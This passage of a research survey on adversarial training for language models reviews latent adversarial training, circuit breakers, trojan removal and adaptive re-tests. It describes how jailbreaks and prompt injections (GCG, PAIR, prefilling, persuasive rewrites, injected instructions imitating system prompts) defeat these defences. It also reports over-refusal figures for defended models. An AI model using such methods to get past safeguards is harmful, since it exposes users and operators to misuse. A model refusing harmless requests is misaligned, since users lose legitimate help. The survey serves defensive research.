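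Training with latent attacks worked best for images. On ImageNet, it gave the best combinations of clean accuracy and robustness, both to the trojans and to 18 kinds of attack not used in training. A text classifier trained on Redwood Research's injury data gained much less, about 1% on the team's combined measure of ordinary and robust performance.

For Llama 2 7B Chat, attacking activations removed the trojans better with one training dataset, and attacking embeddings removed them better with another, although the trojans were the same. Some settings of each method entrenched a trojan further. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so the claim about unforeseen failures had good support for images but little for chat models.

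#### Choosing a harmful target

In this first version, the attacker only tried to make the correct answer less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a specific harmful answer to aim for, as CAT does. For Llama 2 7B Chat, they changed activations in layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate limit for each layer, and also attacked the embeddings.

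The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B. Both trained versions learned to favour refusals over harmful answers, but only the second still favoured them under attack. "Many-shot" means filling the prompt with examples of compliance, and they combined this technique with GCG.

| Test | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with internal attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
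| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling success | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Many-shot success | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU exam score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

Refusal training without attacks had already prevented most of GCG's successes. Adding the internal attacks to training prevented about three-quarters of the rest, and only the version trained with them resisted PAIR better than the original model. On Llama 2, the full method needed nine times as many passes as refusal training, while R2D2 needed more than 6,500 times as many. R2D2 took about 36 times as many processor hours as the full method.

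LAT caused almost no over-refusal on the test in the last row, but it caused much more on XSTest, a harder test which includes 250 harmless requests that look risky. *MixAT* reports that the original Llama 3 answered 98.0% of these requests and the released LAT model answered 63.6%.

LAT models trained from Zephyr showed a steep trade-off between resisting attacks and answering XSTest requests. One version answered 93.2% of the XSTest requests, but at least one of the attacks in the comparison succeeded on 97.5% of the harmful requests. Another version reduced that attack success rate to 52.5% but answered only 38.4% of the XSTest requests.

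Sheshadri and colleagues also tested their method on five language models in which an earlier team had planted trojans. Ordinary preference training mostly failed to remove the trojans. Adding latent attacks removed all five without using the triggers, and left exam scores less than one percentage point below those from preference training alone. But the training used examples of harmful text, so the developers had to know roughly what the trojan would make the model do, even if they did not know its trigger.

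*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that LAT's training attacks produce too narrow a range of harmful behaviour, and proposes an attacker with no fixed target. However, removing the target does not guarantee broader protection. Sheshadri and colleagues had already found that the earlier untargeted version of LAT did about as well as their targeted version against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

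Other researchers have tried to reduce the data and computation that LAT needs. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that LAT needs more than 150,000 examples, and that training on abstract personality traits gives comparable robustness with about a thousandth as many. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes adjusting only a small part of the model and calculating the attack on a cut-down copy. Its experiments cover text classifiers, so they do not show whether the savings carry over to chat models.

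### Circuit breakers

CAT and LAT train a model to refuse even when its internal state is disturbed. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breakers, which instead change the internal state that accompanies a harmful answer so that the model can't use it to continue. Zou had earlier led the team behind GCG.

The method needs no search for attacks. It uses a set of harmful texts and a set of ordinary ones, and compares the activations of the model in training with those of a frozen copy of the original. The loss is

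c₁ · max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)) + c₂ · ‖b_old − b_new‖,

where *h* is an activation from a harmful text and *b* is an activation from an ordinary one. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the old activation were (3, 4), for example, training might turn it into (4, −3). The new vector is just as long, but the cosine is (3 × 4 − 4 × 3)/25 = 0, so later layers no longer receive the signal they used to continue the harmful answer. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text close to what they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

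A safety-trained model that reads a harmful request may enter a state associated with refusing. Zou and colleagues wanted training to reach the state in which the model produces harmful answers, so they removed many of the requests and kept only the answers. The ordinary set included general conversations and the XSTest requests. For Llama 3, they added examples of refusals so that the model would keep its ability to refuse.

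The table gives attack success rates on *HarmBench* requests. "Embedding attack" means a search over input vectors instead of tokens.

| Test | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
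| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| MT-Bench score | 7.6 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 8.1 | 8.0 |

Circuit breakers did slightly worse than R2D2 against GCG, the attack R2D2 trained on, and much better against the others. The prefilling result is consistent with the design, which acts on the harmful answer itself rather than on whether the model starts to give it. These results come from the team that developed circuit breakers. The embedding results did not hold up in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024), where a slightly changed attack reached 100% success.

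Zou and colleagues argued that a developer doesn't need to anticipate every attack, because a harmful answer involves similar internal states whichever prompt produced it. The developer still has to anticipate the kinds of harmful answer, because when the team trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm, each model protected best against its own category. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, protected against the other categories better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime.

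The method also increased refusals of harmless requests from real users, from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. XSTest would not have been a fair test of this because the training data included it.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports a separate comparison of over-refusal rates. For Llama 3 8B, the rate was 39.5% after refusal training, 28.5% after LAT and 16.5% after adding circuit breakers. For Llama 2 7B, it was 51.0% after refusal training, 17.5% after CAT and 17.0% with circuit breakers. Plain refusal training can therefore cause more over-refusal than methods that work on internal vectors, so attacking those vectors can't be the only cause.

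### What a small ball of embeddings leaves out

CAT's training attacks stay inside a small ball around each embedding, and most points in such a ball correspond to no token. To estimate how small the ball is, suppose all embeddings have length 1 and those of unrelated tokens are at right angles. Two such embeddings are then √2, or about 1.41, apart. If the ball's radius ε is 0.05, the distance to the nearest other token is about 28 times the radius.

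Real embeddings are less evenly spread, with related tokens closer together. But the ball also keeps the number of tokens fixed, so it can't contain a prompt with an added 20-token suffix or a request rewritten as a story. If CAT protects against such prompts, it must be because their effects inside the model are similar to those of small changes to the original embeddings.

*MixAT* describes a way to move the ball. The method first paraphrases a harmful request as an attempt at persuasion, using one of 40 strategies, and then runs the embedding attack around the paraphrase. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases of a request *x*, the training attacks come from

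{x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}.

Half the training batches use these combined attacks, and the rest use embedding attacks on the plain requests. The table compares the results for Zephyr 7B on 40 harmful requests. A request counts under "Any attack" if at least one attack in the evaluation, including some not shown, succeeded on it.

| Training | GCG | Persuasive paraphrases | PAIR | Any attack | XSTest requests answered |
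|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Paraphrases and embedding attacks, separately | 10.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

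PAIR's success rates vary a lot between papers. Against R2D2, it succeeded 7.5% of the time here and 48.0% in *HarmBench*, so the rows are better compared with one another than with results from other papers.

CAT resisted GCG but not paraphrases, while training on paraphrases had the opposite result. Each left at least 70% of the requests open to at least one attack. Training on both kinds of attack separately lowered that to 22.5%, and combining them in the same prompt lowered it to 15.0%. The difference between those two results is only three requests out of 40, but the model trained on combined attacks also answered many more harmless requests. Tramèr and Boneh had found a similar gap in image classifiers, where training on two kinds of change separately gave weaker protection against mixtures of them.

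Adding GCG attacks to a tenth of the training mix roughly halved the remaining failures but raised the cost from about $11 to $80. It also reduced the share of XSTest requests the model answered from 74.0% to 56.4%.

Over-refusal was worse on other models. With MixAT, Llama 3 8B answered 40.0% of XSTest, down from 98.0%, and its MT-Bench score fell from 7.3 to 5.6. Qwen 2.5 32B answered 47.2%, down from 98.8%. At least one attack still succeeded on 25.0% of harmful requests to Llama 3 and 7.5% of those to Qwen.

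In one experiment, the researchers generated all the attacks in advance on the original model instead of attacking the current model throughout training. For Llama 3, this raised the share of requests open to at least one attack from 25.0% to 52.5%. The paraphrasing strategies and attack method were the same, so this is direct evidence that language models, like image classifiers, benefit from training on attacks generated against their current weights.

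### A theory of why embedding attacks help

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, tried to explain mathematically why training on vectors protects against attacks on tokens. They studied a linear transformer, which is much simpler than an LLM. Its prompt contains *N* worked examples of a regression problem, each pairing some numbers with an answer, and the model predicts the answer to a new case.

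During training, the attacker changes the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. In the test, the attacker instead changes the original numbers in the last *M* examples by up to ρ, which stands in for a jailbreak suffix. Fu and Wang proved that the error under this second attack is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant.

The σ values are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε increases the denominator, which lowers the limit on the error. Training against changes in one space can therefore protect against changes in another.

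The theorem explains less about chat models than this suggests. The test attacker can change the numbers smoothly, while a real attacker has to swap whole tokens. The formula also contains the trained embedding matrix, which could change with ε. The constant keeps the limit from falling to zero, however large ε becomes.

The formula suggests that very large and very small singular values both harm robustness. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty to CAT that pulls the singular values towards their average, and called the result ER-CAT. The table shows GCG success rates and the share of ordinary instructions on which a judging model preferred the tested model's answer to an older OpenAI model's.

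| Model | GCG: original | GCG: CAT | GCG: ER-CAT | Preferred: original | Preferred: CAT | Preferred: ER-CAT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
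| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Both CAT and ER-CAT made every model less useful, and Mistral lost more than two-thirds of its usefulness score with either method. Compared with CAT, ER-CAT left Vicuna and Mistral much more useful but slightly less robust. On the other four models, it lowered GCG's success rate but made the answers slightly worse, or much worse for Llama 3.1.

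It is doubtful that the new penalty caused the improvements. ER-CAT also gave the safety losses a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in CAT, which alone might have made some models more useful. When Fu and Wang varied the strength of the penalty between 0.2 and 1.0, the results changed little and in no clear direction. They suggested that the training algorithm had cancelled much of the effect by automatically rescaling the gradients.

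### Wider data and prompt injection

Embedding attacks start from the requests in the training set, so they may miss entire kinds of phrasing. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that adversarially trained models still fail when someone puts a request in the past tense or translates it. They attribute this to training sets that cover too little of what people might write. Their method generates varied and plausible harmful prompts with a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing one token after another, and then runs embedding attacks around those prompts. They report much higher robustness than with earlier methods. Like MixAT, the method uses text prompts to reach distant parts of the input space and gradients to search near them.

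*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against prompt injection that uses a language model to search for stronger attacks during training, in ordinary text instead of embeddings. The earlier defence was trained on a fixed attack template, and the strongest adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 95% of the time. Adding the search cut the success rates of three adaptive attacks by factors of 1.5 to 14.5.

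Methods that work on internal vectors may be less suited to defending against prompt injection. CAT, targeted LAT and circuit breakers all teach a model to avoid recognisably harmful answers, but an injected instruction can be harmless in itself, such as a request to send an email. To resist prompt injection, a model has to ignore such an instruction because of where it came from, even if it would follow the same instruction from its user.

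## 2024 to 2026: Trained defences tested again with adaptive attacks

By mid-2024, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training (LAT) had reduced the success rates of several automated attacks on Llama 3 to a few per cent. Most of the apparent protection disappeared when researchers tested these and other trained defences with human attackers, and later with search programs tuned to each defence.

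### People attacking over several turns

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four defended versions of Llama 3 8B against experienced red-teamers at the data company Scale AI. Up to three red-teamers separately tried each of 240 harmful requests from *HarmBench*, for at most 30 minutes each. They worked through a chat interface, so they could hold a conversation with the model but had no access to its weights or probabilities.

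The team also ran six attack programs with their default settings on three of the defences. Each program had to succeed with a single message, although two could use the model's gradients. The fourth defence, Cygnet, was a closed model with its own form of circuit breakers, so the table gives its developers' figures for automated attacks. DERTA trains a model to refuse at later points in its reply as well as at the start.

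| Defence | People | GCG | PAIR | Any of the programs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 2.9% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

DERTA was already weak against automated attacks, but the other three defences had looked strong until people attacked them. Llama 2 Chat had shown the reverse pattern, resisting human-written templates but failing against GCG. The automated results also poorly predicted how the defences would rank against people. Circuit breakers and LAT had similar scores against automated attacks, but people succeeded against LAT much more often. Cygnet had the best automated score but did worse than circuit breakers against people.

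Lenient marking probably did not inflate the human figures. A second person had to approve each jailbreak, and GPT-4o then checked the approved ones and rejected 6% to 12% of them. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Some red-teamers complained that the defended models refused harmless questions or ended harmless conversations.

The study can't show whether people did better than the programs because they were human or because they had more turns. About 92% of the successful conversations needed more than one turn, so the extra turns mattered. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly, since human red-teaming costs far more than running the programs and the two kinds of attacker worked under different limits.

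*Adaptive Adversaries*, a later benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li, used language models to attack AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attacker could learn from earlier replies, but the defending model saw each message as a new interaction. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first turn and 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds. Fifteen independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 14% of the time, so simple repetition might explain much of the increase.

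### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, published a broader re-test of 12 defences. Three add protective wording to the prompt, three train the model, four use a separate filter, and two rely on information hidden from the attacker. Most of their designers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

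The team used four kinds of attacker:

- The gradient attacker was GCG, which they ran against only one defence, an optimised protective prompt called RPO.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that proposed an attack, saw the reply and a score, and revised its attempt over five rounds. It did this in 32 separate sessions for each target, and training then adjusted its weights to favour the approaches that had scored well.
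- The search attacker kept a pool of promising attacks. One language model rewrote them and another scored the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries to the target.
- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Each defence faced only the attacks that seemed most likely to work against it, so none faced all four. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of the paper describing the defence.

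### The defences that used training

The three trained defences were StruQ, Meta SecAlign and circuit breakers. StruQ and Meta SecAlign train a model to follow its user's instructions and ignore any in the data it reads.

In Nasr and colleagues' tests of StruQ, the attacker had to make the model output a chosen phrase instead of answering the user's question. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in every case, mostly by imitating system-level instructions. This suggests that the model had learned to recognise particular injections better than it had learned where its instructions should come from.

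The same kind of attacker succeeded on 100% of the *HarmBench* requests against circuit breakers. That defence had already failed in narrower tests, including Schwinn's attack on embeddings. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) also describes work by others in which a gradient search defeated defences of this general type by optimising for both a harmful answer and activations that looked harmless.

Meta SecAlign gives the clearest before-and-after comparison because it is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, which Nasr and colleagues also tested. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks, such as reading email, and encounters an injected instruction meant to redirect it. Meta SecAlign's designers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and Nasr and colleagues measured 5%. The last column of the table leaves out scenarios in which the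 search never succeeded.

| Model, with no other defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Training cut the success rate of the fixed attack to a seventh of its earlier level, but barely changed the success rate of the search. A typical successful search took 37 queries instead of 14, which is a real but small gain against an attacker who can send hundreds of queries automatically. The fixed attack was also a poor test of GPT-5 Mini, a newer model, which had a perfect score against it even though the search still succeeded in three-quarters of the scenarios.

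These three defences were not simply trained on hand-crafted attacks. Nasr and colleagues describe the defences' training examples as a mixture of programmed heuristics and optimisation, but that description fits some of the defences only loosely. Chen and colleagues, who developed SecPO, say that Meta SecAlign used no adversarial training. Circuit breakers learn from harmful texts without searching for attacks.

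### How far the lesson from image classifiers applies

Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with image classifiers, where training on fixed or weak attacks failed and only robust optimisation gave meaningful protection.

Their experiments support the first part of this comparison better than the second. The 12 defences did not include R2D2, CAT or LAT, so the results don't show how a chat model trained on fresh attacks would have done. The nearest case was Data Sentinel, a detector trained with a min-max objective to catch adaptive prompt injections. The detector prompts a language model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. Its designers reported that it missed almost no attacks, including ones made with GCG. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past it in every case and redirected the protected model about as well as if there had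 been no defence. Including an attacker in the training loop is therefore not enough if the defence later faces a much stronger one.

Later work on prompt injection tests the value of better training attacks more directly. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares three ways of training a defence with reinforcement learning. It tests the resulting defences against fixed attacks that differ from those used in training, and against an adaptive genetic search, which repeatedly mutates and recombines its best attempts.

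| Training | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed attacks only | 26.0% | 50.0% | 44.3% |
| Attacks from a red-teaming stage | 4.2% | 17.5% | 55.7% |
| Red-teaming attacks, plus reasoning about the user's task and a broader reward | 2.9% | 7.5% | 60.8% |

Most of the improvement came from changing the source of the training attacks, which lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks by about two-thirds. The model also became more useful. Teaching it to consider whether an instruction served the user's task then cut the remaining success rate by more than half.

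Chen and colleagues report a similar gain from SecPO, which lowered the average success rate of adaptive attacks from 92.6% with Meta SecAlign's recipe to 9.2%. They changed the loss function as well as the attacks, so the gain can't be attributed to the search alone. To save computing, they also reused attacks found on a small model to train a larger one, which meant the larger model trained on a fixed set.

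Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may repeat the same attack many times, so a developer who counts attacks may overestimate what the model has learned.

### People, search programs and gradients

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search program in 29 scenarios, each combining a model, a task and a defence. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search program succeeded in 69%.

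The 100% figure overstates how reliable any one person was, because it combines the efforts of everyone who tried a scenario, which could be several hundred people. The search had only one run at each scenario. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Several independent runs of the search might have brought it closer to 100%, because its results varied a lot between runs.

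Most individual human attempts failed too. When the defence repeated the user's request after the untrusted text, at most 0.3% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini. The contest still produced successful attacks on that defence, because so many people kept trying.

Training can make a model harder for people to attack, even when they adapt. *IH-Challenge* (2026) presents a dataset for teaching models which instructions should take priority. In one test, 127 paid workers attacked GPT-5 Mini before and after it was trained on this dataset. For each combination of model and task type, those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510. Their success rate fell from 36.2% of tasks to 11.7%, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, compared with 33). The test tasks came from the same dataset used for training, so the result is weaker evidence about other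 kinds of task.

Gradient attacks played a small part in the 2025 re-test. Against RPO, GCG succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. Nasr and colleagues considered gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommended methods that write and revise ordinary text. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents can now design gradient-based optimisers that outperform more than 30 earlier methods, so gradient attacks may become more reliable.

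An optimised input can be a string of nonsense found with gradients, but it can also be a polite paragraph that a language model has rewritten 40 times in response to a score. A defence that blocks GCG suffixes, such as a filter for improbable text, may do nothing against such a paragraph.

The quality of the optimiser matters as much as its type. *PISmith* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign with three existing search methods, including PAIR and TAP, which had average success rates of 11%, 16% and 21%. An earlier reinforcement-learning attacker reached 48% with one attempt and 70% with ten, and the paper's own new attacker did better still. Someone who tested only with PAIR and TAP could have concluded that the model was fairly robust to adaptive attacks.

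### Fixed disguises and iterative attacks on Claude

Newer commercial models resist fixed attacks much better. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three of Anthropic's Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. The attacker saw only the models' text replies. Franco counted a reply as harmful if at least four of five judging models, each from a different company, classified it that way.

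The fixed disguises included encodings, ciphers and role-play templates. The persuasion attack rewrote each request once to make it sound more acceptable, without feedback from the target. PAIR and TAP revised their prompts repeatedly. Franco ran PAIR on only some of the requests and added Fable 5.1 in a later round with two of the four attacks.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
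| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fixed disguises made up about 70% of all attempts on the first two models and almost never worked. PAIR and TAP produced 76% of the confirmed jailbreaks against Opus 4.8 and 92% of those against Fable 5. One would expect this pattern if developers had trained thoroughly on well-known templates, but the study had no access to Anthropic's training data, so this cause is unconfirmed.

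Against Fable 5.1, however, a single persuasive rewrite worked almost as often as TAP. The later round used a different attacking model, which may explain some of the difference from Fable 5. Around half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came at the first of its three steps, when it had little or no feedback to learn from, so its advantage did not come entirely from learning. Part of the gap between fixed disguises and iterative attacks may arise because a capable language model writes a more convincing prompt for each request than a template can.

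An attack's success rate can also be low because the model often returns no text. Fable 5 returned none in 44% of the TAP and persuasion attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only the attempts that received a reply, TAP's success rates were nearly equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

Smaller models may still be vulnerable to old ways of disguising requests. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Their judging model rated 62.3% of the replies to disguised requests as at least partly harmful, but only 7.1% as fully harmful. They had not checked the judge against human labels, and an early check by a non-expert found much less harm.

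### The argument over how to test defences

Adaptive tests give the attacker advantages that many real attackers lack. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program each filter's confidence score, and gave their reinforcement-learning attacker a description of the defence in advance. They defended this choice by saying that security researchers normally assume an attacker who knows the system. They wanted to find out whether a defence works at all, not to measure how hard it is to break.

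Keeping a defence secret helped the defender only a little. One defence, MELON, runs an agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. Against one model protected by MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full information. The people in the contest also succeeded without knowing whether a defence was present.

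The objection about how much computation attacks need is harder to answer. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that complies on the first attempt and one that complies only on the tenth both have a success rate of 100% after ten attempts. They propose measuring how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on half the requests. For the final version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, the average was about 26 trillion arithmetic operations per request with human-written templates, 72 trillion with PAIR and 504 trillion with GCG.

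An attacker who wanted results from that model with little effort would use the templates. Optimised attacks are the better test of whether a harmful input exists, but they are not always the most likely threat. If a model still fails against templates, its developer should probably fix that before adding a stronger defence.

Nasr and colleagues' query counts give some idea of the effort an attack takes, although they did not set out to measure it. For every combination of model and defence they tested, the median successful search needed 110 queries or fewer, and for most combinations it needed fewer than 60. Successful attacks therefore took few queries, but each query also required computation by the attacking models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated the cost in money by testing how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical,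 biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of two leading models failed for less than $300 each, and those of two others held.

Success rates from different studies are also hard to compare. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), nobody can rank the existing defences overall, because researchers have tested them with different levels of access and different budgets. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) adds that small datasets and unreliable judges can make fair comparison impossible. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) partly addresses the problem with a toolbox that records the queries, running time and computation each attack uses, so that researchers can compare attacks under the same budget.

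Stronger attackers make it harder to judge whether an attack has succeeded, because an optimiser will exploit flaws in the scoring as readily as flaws in the defence. In one of the StruQ experiments, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to score highly by repeating a string many times, which made the model likely to echo it but revealed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand. They also acknowledge that their figures are not comparable across defences.

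Even a well-run adaptive test can't prove a defence is secure. *Claudini* proposes that new defences should at least survive attacks designed by AI agents, but Nasr and colleagues warn developers not to treat any particular set of attacks as a target. A model trained to beat the published attack programs could pass a test built from them and still fail against a new attack, as Data Sentinel did after doing well against GCG.

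A defence that fails these tests may still be worth using. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block unskilled or opportunistic attackers, and the same reasoning applies to training. Meta SecAlign stopped most fixed injections, and few people who copy an attack from a website will run a search themselves. This protection lasts only until skilled attackers publish their successful prompts, which anyone can then reuse. It also has to outweigh any loss of usefulness for ordinary users. With the filter PIGuard in place, the share of AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed fell from 74% to 39%, and the search attack still succeeded 71% of the time.

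## 2025 to 2026: Compute, model scale and adversarial training in deployed models

The adaptive tests of 2024 and 2025 mostly gave each attacker a single amount of computation and left each defence unchanged. With more computation, an attacker can search for longer, and a developer can train for longer or use a larger model. From 2025, researchers measured whether attackers or developers gain more from the extra computation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also described how they use generated attacks to train the systems they sell.

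### Larger models and longer attacks

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran three attacks on two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion weights).

Six of the seven tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive or which of two replies is more harmless. Wrong answers are easy to recognise in these tasks, so the team avoided the unreliable judges that complicate jailbreak research. In the seventh task, Qwen chat models had to refuse harmful requests.

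All three attacks added a short string to the end of the input. One tried random tokens, one was GCG, and the third, BEAST, built its string one token at a time while keeping the seven most promising versions.

Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost 100% of the time and the largest less than 20%. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. Larger Qwen chat models were better at resisting attacks on their refusals, but these models had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from it.

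The team then trained the classifiers against GCG. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked inputs to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. They increased the attack from 8 GCG steps to 64 during training because short attacks soon stopped working. This is close to robust optimisation, although they generated new attacks once per round instead of at every update.

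Five rounds of adversarial training cut GCG's success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size tested. Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed level or improved, unlike in most of the image experiments. But a classifier only has to stay accurate on one narrow task, so this is weak evidence about whether a chat model would stay useful.

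Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more computation in total, because each round cost more.

#### Which attacks the training covered

Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, the weaker of the two searches, and against GCG runs twice as long as any used in training. Training on random tokens gave much less protection against GCG, lowering its success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75% and helping large models even less. Similarly, training image classifiers on FGSM, a weak attack, did not prepare them for stronger ones.

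The position of the string affected the results more than changes to the search did. When GCG inserted its tokens nine-tenths of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection, while some small ones stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, no model was reliably protected, although the team ran that test only once per model because of its cost.

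#### How to read the curves

Howe and colleagues plot the attack success rate ρ against κ, the computation spent on attacking one input. They fit straight lines on scales that correspond to the formula

ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10^b × κ^a.

The left side is the odds of success, and the slope *a* measures how quickly the odds improve with more computation. If *a* were 1, doubling the computation would double the odds. A success rate of 1% would rise to about 2%, and a rate of 50% would rise to 67%.

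To compare models of different sizes, the team measures an attack's compute as a percentage of the compute used in the target model's original training. On the spam task, an attack using 0.0001% of that compute succeeded against Pythia 50% of the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the original training compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

For the largest Pythia model, the original training took about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, the attack about 2 × 10^16 and the adversarial training about 2 × 10^17. The adversarial training thus used about ten times as much compute as one attack, and it cut the attacker's chance of success from 50% to less than 10%.

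#### Who gains more from extra spending

A second set of curves shows how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time as the defender uses more compute for training, with both amounts on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that the attacker must double its compute each time the defender does to keep the same success rate. With a slope of 0.5, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only ten times as much.

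The slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gained when both sides doubled their compute. But the curves also moved up and to the left as models grew, so the attacker needed more compute to overcome a given amount of training. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. However, they are extrapolating from small classifiers, and the best image classifiers had also improved with scale without coming close to solving the problem.

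The curves measure the compute needed to attack a single input. A developer trains the model once, while an attacker who needs a new string for each input has to run the attack every time, so the defender's position may be better than the slope suggests. The defender's position gets worse if one string works on many inputs, as GCG's shared suffixes did.

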